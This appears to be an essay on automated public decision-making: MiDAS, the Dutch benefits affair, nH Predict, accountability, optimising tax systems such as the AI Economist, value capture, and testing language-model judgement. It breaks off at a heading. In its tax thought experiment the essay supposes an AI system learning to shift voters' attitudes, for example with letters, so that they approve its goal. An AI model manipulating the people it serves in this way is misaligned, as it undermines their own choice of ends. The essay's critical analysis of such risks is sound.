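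Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe research on a program that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Its designers had hoped to reduce the staff's subjective judgements and biases, but the researchers found that the program's recommendations were racially biased and that staff reduced this bias by overriding mistaken recommendations. The staff had little information about how the program worked, and some invented a kind of group game to learn more about it.

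The doctors in the American care-management programme had far less success in correcting a biased risk score. One likely reason is that screeners in Allegheny County had a report about each family, while the doctors saw mainly the patients selected by the score and so had little way of learning what it had missed about the others.

Saxena and Guha's own evidence comes from two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency. Caseworkers had to collect information about families for the algorithms and then do extra work to repair the disruption that unreliable results caused, under the same time pressure as before. One simple tool did help caseworkers make their own decisions about children who had suffered trauma, and families had better outcomes. But the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly, which is difficult for agencies that turn to software because they are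 short of staff and money.

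## Costs left out of the calculation, and who answers for them

An agency pays for the hours its caseworkers spend repairing the disruption caused by an unreliable program, and so may notice them, but it does not pay for claimants' hours. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality, and their usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Similarly, people whom an automated agency wrongly refuses or accuses may lose time, money and health that never appear in its budget. If they lose more in total than the agency saves, the saving is false, even if the agency's accounts are correct.

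### The accounts of an invented agency

All the figures in this example are invented. An agency decides 20,000 claims a year. New software saves it $1 million a year in wages, after the cost of the software, but wrongly refuses a $2,000 benefit to 1,000 people whom its staff would have paid. A claimant who appeals always wins but receives the money late. Her appeal takes $500 of the agency's staff time and $300 of her own, and the delay does her $700 of harm, perhaps because she puts off seeing a dentist. A claimant who does not appeal loses the $2,000 and suffers another $1,500 of harm from going without it.

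The $2,000 is a transfer from the claimant to the agency, so however unfair it is to her, it cancels out when gains and losses are added up across the whole public. Her other losses do not cancel out, because nobody else gains from them.

Let *W* be the number of wrongful refusals and *a* the share of those people who appeal. The agency's yearly gain in dollars is

1,000,000 − 500*aW* + 2,000(1 − *a*)*W*

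and the whole public's gain is

1,000,000 − 1,500*aW* − 1,500(1 − *a*)*W* = 1,000,000 − 1,500*W*

The software therefore costs more than it saves overall if it wrongly refuses more than about 667 people, or 3.3% of all claims. With 1,000 wrongful refusals, the public loses $500,000 a year, while the agency's own gain or loss depends on how many people appeal.

| Share who appeal | Mistakes the agency learns of | Agency's gain | Public's gain |
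|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | $500,000 | −$500,000 |
| 50% | 500 | $1,750,000 | −$500,000 |
| 10% | 100 | $2,750,000 | −$500,000 |

If only a tenth of wrongly refused claimants appeal, an agency that counts only successful appeals as mistakes will think it gets 0.5% of claims wrong, when the true figure is 5%. Its accounts will also look better than if everyone had appealed. One more wrongful refusal costs the agency money on average only if 500*a* is greater than 2,000(1 − *a*), that is, if more than 80% of these claimants appeal. Below that rate, each extra mistake adds to the apparent saving, even if nobody at the agency intends this or knows about it.

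The public's loss is the same in every row because, with these figures, appealing and not appealing cost the same overall. If going without the money leads to something worse, such as eviction, the public loses more when fewer people appeal.

Appeals can also make a system look worse than it is, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Suppose 100 people receive refusals, ten appeal and nine win. The share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, because the other 90 were never appealed, so a critic can't conclude that 90% were wrong. Checking a random sample of refusals would give a much better estimate.

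A fair account also includes outsiders' gains. If the software lets the agency pay 15,000 other claimants one week sooner, and each values that at $40, the public gains another $600,000. The overall loss of $500,000 becomes a gain of $100,000, although the 1,000 people the agency refused could still complain of unreasonable treatment.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. According to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. The agency laid off several hundred staff around the same time. By August 2015 the system had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless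 claimants falsely accused* (2024), the state later acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions and automatically imposing large penalties, which could reach four times the disputed benefit.

Unlike the agency in the invented example, which only kept money, Michigan's agency also took money from people. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) lists paychecks and income tax refunds among the assets the state wrongfully seized.

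Accounts of MiDAS usually give its error rate as 93%, but they differ on what the figure covers. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies it to more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it only to findings that no human had reviewed, and reports that the state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000. The second version fits these numbers better, because a 93% error rate would produce just over 20,000 false findings if the software alone had decided about 22,000 cases. The number of confirmed false findings rose as the state reviewed more cases.

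Appeals revealed only part of the problem. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state audit in February 2016 found that appeals had upheld the fraud finding in just 8% of cases. That figure alone is weak evidence about the people who never appealed. Two months later, the auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. The agency thus helped cause the low appeal rate that hid its mistakes. MiDAS also re-examined claims up to six years old, and some of the people it accused had to defend claims from 2007.

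In 2017, the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to review the cases and reverse false findings. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs were entitled to compensation, and the state agreed that October to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the plaintiffs had sued. The settlement covers only people from whom the state took money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the AI Incident Database, so it excludes many who lost money earlier.

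A refund returns the money but does not give back the time people lost or undo what happened to them while they were without it. Nobody can put an exact price on those losses. If each of the 40,000 people lost $1,500 beyond the refunded money, as in the invented example, the total would be $60 million, and MiDAS would have had to save the state that much in under two years for the public to break even. The system cost about $50 million. It was also a poor way to reduce fraud, since almost all of its unreviewed findings were false.

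### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A risk model, a harsh repayment rule and the conduct of officials each caused a different part of the harm, though many writers present the affair as the failure of an algorithm.

The model scored applications for risk, and officials then checked those with high scores. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, writes that the government presented the scoring as an objective replacement for human judgement, and that the model treated low income and dual nationality as signs of deceit. That was discriminatory, but a high score alone did not take away anyone's benefit.

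Until 2019, Dutch officials and courts read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare fees had no right to any of the benefit. Suppose a year's childcare costs €11,000, the benefit covers €10,000 of it, and a mother can prove that she paid €10,800. Under a proportionate rule she would have to repay about €180, but under the Dutch rule she would have had to repay all €10,000.

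Officials then made it hard for parents to put things right. The Ministerie van Financiën's July 2026 letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), lists conduct that counts as biased treatment when a parent seeks redress. This includes stopping a benefit without looking at the individual case, demanding too many documents, failing to ask for a missing one, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

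O'Sullivan blames a statistical model that carried out an instruction to recover as much money as possible without regard to due process. He is right that the state gained from correct accusations while the accused bore all the harm from false ones. But the model only ranked files for officials to act on. If the office had picked families at random, the same officials applying the same rule would still have ruined them. A fairer model, such as the one Amsterdam later tried to build for its own welfare checks, would have spread the losses more evenly without making any family's loss smaller.

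The losses also reached the parents' children. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, in De Dagelijkse Standaard, reports that the office reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother over eight benefit years, part of it rightly. The office deducted her debts from her housing and health benefits, and deductions from her wages left her with €1,359 a month out of €3,718 before tax. A court in The Hague held the state liable to her three children too, because officials could have foreseen that the demands would harm the whole family. The court treated the case as exceptional, so other children cannot automatically rely on the ruling.

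Like the Australian government after Robodebt, the Dutch state is now paying costs it had left out of its calculation. According to official answers to parliamentary questions in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), it had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025. They receive at least €30,000, and on average about €40,400 after a full assessment. By then the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion, out of a total budget of €11.3 billion. The amount spent comes to about €158,000 per recognised parent, nearly four times the average award, though it also covers expenses such as clearing debts and running the scheme.

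These sums measure what the state is spending on redress, which may differ widely from what families lost. A quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised. But the newspaper NRC claimed in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete, but also said that only a complete reassessment could settle the question and that she would not order one.

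Providing redress quickly has conflicted with assessing each family individually. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that calculates each family's actual losses, and Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) estimates that it would have needed another 15 years to reach them all. The government has asked them to use quicker routes that pay standard amounts for each kind of damage. Joop's opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* objects that standard amounts treat two years of hardship like sixteen. Parents can still ask for an individual calculation, but they must then show it is plausible that the benefits office caused their losses. Even with the quicker routes, the government will probably miss its target of settling all financial claims by the end of 2027, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde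 Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Private firms can shift costs in the same way, and a pending American case concerns whether UnitedHealth did. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private policies that provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The plans cover medically necessary care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar earlier patients to estimate how much of this care she will need.

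Patients and their families sued in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out their allegations, which no court has yet tested at trial. They say that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide what to cover, and that employees had to follow it or risk dismissal. They say that over 90% of appealed denials are overturned. When a patient wins, they allege, the company immediately denies coverage again, and it pays the few claims that get near the end of the appeals process so that none reaches a court. Many plaintiffs paid for further care themselves, while others went without it. The plaintiffs attribute worsening illness and some deaths to the denials.

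The company rejects this account. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. According to the company, about 2,000 nurses, therapists and other care coordinators can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each one without relying on nH Predict. The company also argues that Congress wanted private plans to control costs by avoiding unnecessary care. This is a fair point about savings in general, since ending a stay wastes nothing if the patient would recover as well at home.

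Even by the company's account, the program has some influence on who faces a denial. Care coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, although the company says the coordinators choose the final date. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that, under internal documents, staff had a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the length the program projected. If that is accurate, managers had turned a forecast into a target, and a patient who healed slowly would count against the employee who looked after her.

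The public evidence does not settle the dispute. The *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the rise does not show how much effect the program had by itself, and some of the extra denials may have been correct. The alleged 90% reversal rate covers only denials that people appealed, so it may not apply to the rest. The order requires the company to hand over documents about the savings it expected on this care, but does not settle whether nH Predict decided coverage.

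Most of the lawsuit has failed because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws the patients relied on. The two remaining claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on the company's written promise that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected customers, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. One measure of damages proposed in the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) is the amount customers overpaid for their insurance. An award on that basis would not reflect what a patient lost by leaving a nursing facility too early.

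Appeals are also a poor remedy for this kind of mistake. A jobless worker who wins an appeal can receive her benefit late, but a patient who misses three weeks of therapy after a stroke may never regain the movement that the therapy would have restored. The judge accepted, for the purpose of letting the case continue, that later payment could not repair such harm.

### Rule by nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it the most tyrannical form of rule, because no one is left to answer for what is being done. A worker accused through MiDAS faced this problem. The clerk on the telephone had not made the finding, the programmers had never seen her file, the managers had only bought the system, and legislators had only set penalties for fraud in general.

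Arendt still held individuals responsible. In a 1964 essay on personal responsibility under dictatorship, she argued that a court can ask a defendant who claims to have been a mere cog why he became one and why he stayed. Someone can likewise ask a Michigan manager why he let fraud findings go out unchecked. Rule by nobody describes what people meet when they try to complain, but it does not excuse those who set up the system.

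The economist Dan Davies explains in *The Unaccountability Machine* how organisations come to work this way. He calls the structures that absorb complaints "accountability sinks".

*The Unaccountability Machine*, Working Library's review of the book of the same name, retells an example from the book. A hotel executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. Later a guest finds that her room is not ready, and the clerk can offer her a voucher but not a room. The clerk did not make the decision, and the executive never hears how it affected her. This can happen without computers. *Accountability sinks*, from 250bpm, describes a couple who take weekly turns at the dishes. When one falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it is not his turn.

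Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", which Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes, under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they are able to change it. This is a fair rule for the hotel clerk, but it should also count the power people had earlier. A manager who installs a system that nobody can override cannot change its decisions afterwards, but he remains accountable for installing it because he could have chosen differently then.

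Matthew Young and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil*, ask why competent officials may fail to see the harm. They draw on the theory of administrative evil, which holds that ordinary people can cause serious and needless harm by doing their jobs properly, without realising they are doing anything wrong. They treat this partly as an information problem between those who delegate a task and those who carry it out. An agency buying a program may be unable to tell a good one from a bad one, because the seller knows more about its faults. Once the program is running, managers may be unable to see how it reaches its results. Young and colleagues offer propositions for research rather than measurements, and accept that artificial intelligence could prevent needless harm as well as cause it.

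The legal scholars Calo and Citron (2021) add a constitutional objection in *The Automated Administrative State*. Legislatures give agencies wide powers because officials are supposed to have expertise and to adapt to new circumstances. If officials cannot explain or adjust their own software, the agency has given up the expertise and adaptability that justified its powers.

Economists' usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes it pay. Dutch courts have tried this on the benefits office, which must pay a penalty when it misses a deadline for deciding on redress. By the end of 2025, judges had set it a deadline 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, concluded that the penalties no longer had any useful effect. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*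 reports that a lower court disagreed and continued to impose €50 a day, up to €15,000, because parents had no other way to enforce a ruling. The penalties put a price on delay, but the office lacked the capacity to decide the cases on time.

### Political choices and the price of an accusation

Some would say that politicians caused these failures and that the software only carried out their wishes. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) notes that Michigan's governor had signed laws restricting eligibility two years before MiDAS. The share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits later fell from 40% to 27%, and MiDAS was not responsible for the effects of those laws. Legislators also set the penalties for fraud, and a government that wanted to be harsh could have done so without software.

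This objection is largely right about the Dutch affair. The model influenced which families officials investigated, but the repayment rule and the officials' conduct caused most of the harm. Whether the objection is right about nH Predict depends on facts the court has yet to establish.

The objection explains less in Michigan. A law against fraud does not require an agency to accuse innocent people, and the decision to issue findings without a human check was separate from the decision to punish fraud severely. Software also lets a government afford more accusations. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an accusation costs $100 in staff time and brings in $2,000 if the accused person pays. An agency that cares only about revenue will accuse people when the chance of payment is above 5%. If software cuts the cost to $1, a chance above 0.05% is enough. The chance of payment also differs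 from the chance of guilt, since an innocent person who never receives a proper notice may still lose her tax refund.

Politicians will accuse more people when accusations become cheaper, even if their wish for revenue hasn't changed. If staff had searched the six years of old claims, the office would have had to pay them for every hour, and somebody reading the files might have noticed that the suspicions were usually wrong.

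## Systems that work as intended at the expense of other values

Even if Michigan had repaired MiDAS so that it accused only people who had committed fraud, some residents might still have objected to a program that searched everyone's claims for signs of dishonesty. They would have been objecting that the system excluded other values, such as privacy or trust. Further repairs could not resolve that objection, because the system would already have been working as intended.

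Mökander and Schroeder think researchers and policymakers have paid too little attention to this kind of complaint. They distinguish systems that fail to do what their owners advertised from systems that work "too well" as tools to a given end. One of their examples of failure is software that guessed people's sex from their faces and made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Its makers quickly improved it after learning of this. Audits and careful engineering can often correct such failures. But if people object to how much control a system gives the state, the same measures may make the problem worse by making that control more reliable.

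As with the red-light camera, whether a system has failed or worked too well depends partly on how its owner states the aim.

### A tax system that experiments on taxpayers

Mökander and Schroeder imagine a country that broadly agrees to reduce economic inequality, an assumption they consider unrealistic. The government then has to find tax rules that will reduce inequality when people respond to them in their own interests. Economic theory gives limited guidance because it simplifies how people behave. Trials help, but a result from one place and time may not hold in another.

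The government therefore gives the task to a reinforcement learning system, which tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well. Its actions are changes to the country's tax rules, and its score measures equality. The system never stops revising the rules, because the economy keeps changing. It experiments on the same population whose taxes it sets, so nobody has to guess whether the results of a small trial will apply to the whole country.

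The designers must first choose the objective. They might combine a measure of wealth inequality with the Gini index of income, which is zero when everyone has the same income and close to one when a single person in a large population receives all the income. Mökander and Schroeder note that it is easier to keep good records of how much money people have than of what they do with it or how it affects their well-being. The designers may therefore choose an objective based on money for convenience, even if voters care more about what people are able to do.

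The designers must also decide which parts of the tax system the program may change, such as what the state taxes, the rates, the exemptions and the credits. Giving it more control lets it reduce inequality in more ways, but also increases the risk of unintended harm.

Their remaining choice is what data to provide. The system would need data on people's income, wealth, attitudes and behaviour. It has to learn how particular people and groups respond to particular rules, so national averages would not be enough. Mökander and Schroeder say the state would have to link all financial transactions to a central database, which even Sweden does not do.

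They imagine that such a system succeeds, without recommending that anyone build it, to ask what people could still object to. They identify three tensions.

### What success could cost

The system pursues equality at the expense of other political values, especially freedom, because it gives the state more control over each person's resources. This conflict is much older than AI, since a parliament that raises taxes to reduce inequality also restricts what people can do with their money, but automation can make it worse. Mökander and Schroeder observe that chance and officials' discretion have always softened the effect of formal laws, and that people might be uncomfortable with their own laws if the state enforced all of them consistently.

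This first tension resembles the problem of leaving attributes out of an objective, although Mökander and Schroeder say that none of their tensions depends on a badly specified goal. They could answer that adding freedom to the objective would not remove the conflict, because somebody would still have to decide how much equality to give up for freedom.

The second tension concerns what citizens owe one another. People may regard tax as a contribution to a shared life. Drawing on Kant, Mökander and Schroeder argue that people should not value each other merely as means, but that the system treats taxpayers as sources of revenue and experimental subjects. They concede that it does so in only one part of people's lives. Ordinary finance ministries also estimate how taxpayers will react to a new rate, so a critic has to explain why the system's continuous experiments are worse.

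One possible practical explanation is that people might become less willing to pay tax if constant experiments gave similar neighbours different bills. The system could then raise less money for redistribution, which would make it self-defeating as well as disrespectful. Mökander and Schroeder cite research by Sven Steinmo and John D'Attoma, who found that people tend to obey laws and trust institutions more where the rules are clear, coherent and consistently applied. Swedes can find out what others pay, and most can file a return with a tap on a phone. In the United States, many exemptions lead people to suspect that others are getting a better deal.

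The third tension is that the system can change people's ends. In theory, citizens choose the ends and the program finds the means, but this program also learns what alters their attitudes. Suppose 55% of voters favour greater equality when it starts. The program learns that people accept higher taxes after receiving a letter that compares their income with other people's, so it sends everyone a letter each year. Ten years later, 80% favour greater equality. The government cannot treat the increase as independent approval of the system, because the system helped to produce it.

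Schools, newspapers and existing taxes also influence what people want, and an accurate letter may simply inform them. The designers could forbid such letters, but the tax rules might still change attitudes in ways nobody planned. This tension is harder to dismiss than the other two because it weakens the government's main justification for the system, which is that the public chose its goal.

### The AI Economist

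Mökander and Schroeder based the technical part of their thought experiment partly on a simulation from *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). In its small economy, players gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some players earn more than others from each house. Every player learns by trial and error to gain money while avoiding work. A planner learns to set income tax rates, and the revenue is shared equally among the players. Unlike the system in the thought experiment, the planner never taxes real people.

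Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives. The first was an average of the players' satisfaction, weighted toward those who earned less. The second was equality multiplied by productivity. For example, a tax that produces 100 units of output and an equality score of 0.5 gets 50 points under this objective, while one that produces 80 units and a score of 0.7 gets 56. The planner would choose the tax with the higher equality score, although someone who cared only about output would choose the other.

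They compared the results with a tax based on economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax. In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula. In the building economy with four players, the planner did more than 8% better on weighted satisfaction and more than 12% better on equality times productivity. With ten players, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

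Saez's analysis assumes that one person's reaction to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on the best builder's income made him buy fewer materials, which reduced the incomes of the players who sold them. The planner could account for this because it learned from the results of the whole economy.

The players also learned to avoid tax legally. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on the rest. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 60. High earners in the simulation similarly moved income between years. The planner's tax still did better than the other taxes by the planner's own measure.

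Voters might have rejected the planner's tax rates anyway. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review that shares an author with the AI Economist, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) report that the planner set rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% on lower incomes. They thought these rates were unlikely to be politically acceptable. The rates did not necessarily harm low earners, since every player received an equal share of the revenue, but the planner's objective did not include whether citizens would regard them as fair.

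Later projects replaced the trained players or the planner with language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner achieved better social outcomes than the Saez tax. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models for both roles in *LLM Economist*. Their abstract claims a similar result, but the Saez tax did better in their detailed comparisons. In one, the language model's tax improved welfare by 93% over American federal rates, and the Saez version by 114%. The Saez version had an advantage because the researchers found it by adjusting the language model's solution.

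*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the AI Economist's ranking of taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the absence of behaviour outside the model. Players cannot hide income, for instance, as real taxpayers sometimes do. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for the real world, and Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. The simulations show that a program can optimise a stated goal in an artificial economy, but not that a government could do the same with real taxpayers or that its citizens would accept the result.

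### Value capture

A measure can also change what people want without any system experimenting on them. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how this happens to a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still developing. An institution or other setting presents them with a simplified version of those values, often as a number. This version then dominates their decisions in that part of life, and they do not adapt it to their own circumstances.

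The philosopher Nguyen describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with friends. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal.

A person can use a number without value capture. Someone may count steps to become healthier, then stop after a few months if she does not feel better. She is still using her wider idea of health to decide whether counting is worthwhile. Value capture has occurred if she still says she values health but in practice judges every day by her steps.

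Nguyen's main example is the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that American law schools once pursued different missions, such as research or serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. After the rankings appeared, most applicants relied on them. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most eventually gave up their missions. Nguyen considers only the students a clear case of value capture. Many of them seem to have adopted the ranking as their own standard of a good legal education, while administrators may have kept their values and given in to pressure.

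People may agree to value capture and benefit from it, as when a step count gets them to exercise. Nguyen objects that institutions need measures they can apply to everybody, and such measures are unlikely to suit each person. He argues that people give up values fitted to their own lives in return for convenience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He enjoyed the sport much more once he began to look for elegant climbs that he could do with control. He does not claim that value capture is always wrong, and he is undecided about whether it violates autonomy.

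Value capture also makes a bad result harder to criticise. If a woman walks for her health and injures her knees by chasing a step count, she has failed by her own standard. But if she has come to want only the steps, she has got what she wanted. A critic must then argue that she has lost something worth having, which requires a premise about what is good for her.

### Poker players and solver tables

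Professional poker may be another example. Players study with solvers, programs that calculate how much each possible action would earn on average. Suppose the pot holds $100 and an opponent bets $50. A player who calls risks $50 to win $150, so if her chance of winning is *p*, her average gain in dollars is

150*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 50

Calling is profitable when *p* is above 25%. Suppose her hand beats only a bluff, and exactly a quarter of her opponent's bets in this situation are bluffs. She gains nothing on average whether she calls or folds, so she cannot exploit him. Players use the term "game theory optimal" for a strategy that has this property throughout the game.

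Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, a review of Recht's book *The Irrational Decision*, reports that professional poker players began memorising tables of such values for big tournaments. It suggests that the theory was better at optimising poker players than at optimising poker, and points to Nguyen's book *The Score* for a wider account of how this happens.

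The tables offer the kind of simple, explicit standard that Nguyen describes, but it is less clear that they replaced anything richer. A professional who plays for money already has a numerical aim, and memorising a table may be the best way to achieve it. One of Nguyen's examples is a student who wants to work for immigration reform and considers a law school's rank because it will affect her influence. Like that student, the professional uses a number without adopting it as her ultimate aim.

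How a player treats a weak opponent would be better evidence. If the opponent folds too often, she can earn more by bluffing more often than the table recommends. A player who does this is using the table as a tool, but one who refuses, and judges her evening by how closely she matched the solver, may have let matching it replace her original aim. This test is imperfect, because a player who is unsure how her opponent will respond may have a financial reason to be cautious. The review reports what players memorise but not what they want, so it does not establish that any of them experienced value capture.

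Even if nobody's values changed, competition may force every professional poker player to learn the tables, and those who enjoyed a variety of playing styles could then find the game duller. Much like the law schools, each player would be responding sensibly to pressure while the game as a whole became more uniform. The review does not treat the change as an improvement, but a spectator who admires accurate play could disagree.

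### Majorities, constraints and public debate

Defenders of the tax system can reply that a democratically chosen end is not irrational just because pursuing it sacrifices other values. Voters who choose equality may know that they will lose some freedom and think the trade worthwhile. If they understood that loss and can reverse the decision, a critic who values freedom more disagrees with them but has not found a mistake in their reasoning.

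This reply is weaker when most of the harm falls on a minority. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a system trained to win players' votes in a game where some started with more coins than others. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, and the system divided the proceeds. It rewarded players for the share of their coins they gave, so someone who gave two out of four was treated the same as someone who gave five out of ten. It also withheld money from those who gave little. Its policy won more votes than several alternatives, including policies run by human players, which shows that designers can make popularity part of an objective.

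However, Tacchetti and colleagues warn that relying on a simple majority may disregard people with legitimate minority views. In one of Karten and colleagues' simulations, two of three workers repeatedly elected each other as planner and left the third about 25% worse off. A vote can therefore authorize a policy that is unfair to the person who lost. Mökander and Schroeder also accept that people in a minority may experience majority rule as just another impersonal force.

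Constraints can protect some of the values that an objective leaves out. Suppose three people would have the following incomes under three possible tax policies.

| Policy | Incomes | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40, 60 | 0.22 |
| B | 25, 35, 45 | 0.13 |
| C | 15, 15, 15 | 0 |

A system that minimises only the Gini index will choose C, which leaves everyone poorer than A or B would. Mökander and Schroeder suggest preventing this with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off people as well off as possible, which selects B. A rule that nobody's income may fall below 20 would also exclude C, and the system would then choose B because it has a lower Gini index than A.

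This works because the state can measure income. A minimum for citizens' sense of obligation to each other is harder to set, but designers can restrict what the system does. They could keep data about attitudes out of it, ban experiments on individuals, or require parliament to approve each change in the tax rules. Such restrictions answer much of the second and third objections, but the system would learn more slowly and might achieve less equality. Somebody still has to decide how strict each restriction should be, and therefore how much equality to sacrifice.

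Mökander and Schroeder also reply that automation forces a government to state its ends precisely, which opens them to debate. Even if citizens don't understand how the system works, they can discuss whether it should aim for equal incomes or equal opportunities. In the AI Economist, for example, the Saez tax always did better than American federal rates on weighted satisfaction, but often did worse on equality times productivity. When the objectives are explicit, people can see that a dispute about which tax is better may be a dispute about what to value.

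A precise objective can still mislead people. Zheng and colleagues call their weighted average of satisfaction "utilitarian", but utilitarians usually count everyone's satisfaction equally, so a citizen who read only the label would miss the extra weight for low earners. The researchers also say it is impossible to explain the planner's tax rates intuitively, so people could debate the goal but not find out why a particular rate served it. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, expressed the hope that open-source code would let many people inspect and debate such policies. It also warned that somebody could manipulate a future version of the system to increase inequality and hide this behind its results.

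Nguyen describes how publishing the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, narrowed the debate. The committee responsible published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to improve their positions, even though a higher rank brought no concrete reward. A published equality score could have the same effect, with politicians arguing over how to raise it and forgetting to ask whether it measures what voters want. Requiring parliament to vote on the objective again every few years would at least give politicians a regular occasion to ask.

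## Whether language models can exercise judgement

The tax system in that thought experiment could optimise only for a goal expressed as a number, and the program that allocated carers could use only facts that had a field on its form. Critics of automation long assumed that every computer had this limit. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, for instance, contrasted human judgement with calculation. Language models, which learn from large collections of text to produce new text, make that assumption harder to defend. A claimant can describe her life in a letter, and a model can reply with a decision and reasons in ordinary words. An assessor can write that a claimant is an amputee instead of entering "none" under foot problems.

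Accepting letters from claimants could make a benefits office more substantively rational, if the language model decides according to the benefit's purpose. It could instead only extend formal rationality, if the model applies the same general rule to more facts than a form can hold. The model's decisions could also depend on things irrelevant to both the rule and its purpose, such as how well the claimant writes.

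### Telling the possibilities apart

The eighty-year-old woman who applied for a carer after her stroke can serve as a test case. Suppose the agency's guidance on "substantial help with daily living" lists washing, dressing and eating, and an investigator sends a model several versions of her letter that differ in one detail.

| Detail changed | If the model applies the guidance | If it judges by the benefit's purpose |
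|---|---|---|
| She can no longer dress herself | Answer may change | Answer may change |
| The daughter who helps her is moving away | No change | Answer may change |
| Her spelling is better | No change | No change |

If better spelling changes the answer, the model is following neither the guidance nor the purpose. The investigator should also send the same letter many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. She can test the stated reasons too. If the stated reason for refusing the claim is that the daughter helps, she can delete the daughter from the letter and send it again. A second refusal would suggest that the daughter's help did not cause the first, unless another fact in the letter was enough by itself.

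An official can pass these tests without caring about the claimant, so passing them does not show that a model cares about her. Officials also sometimes fail them, so the most informative experiments give people and models the same case.

### "Judge AI"

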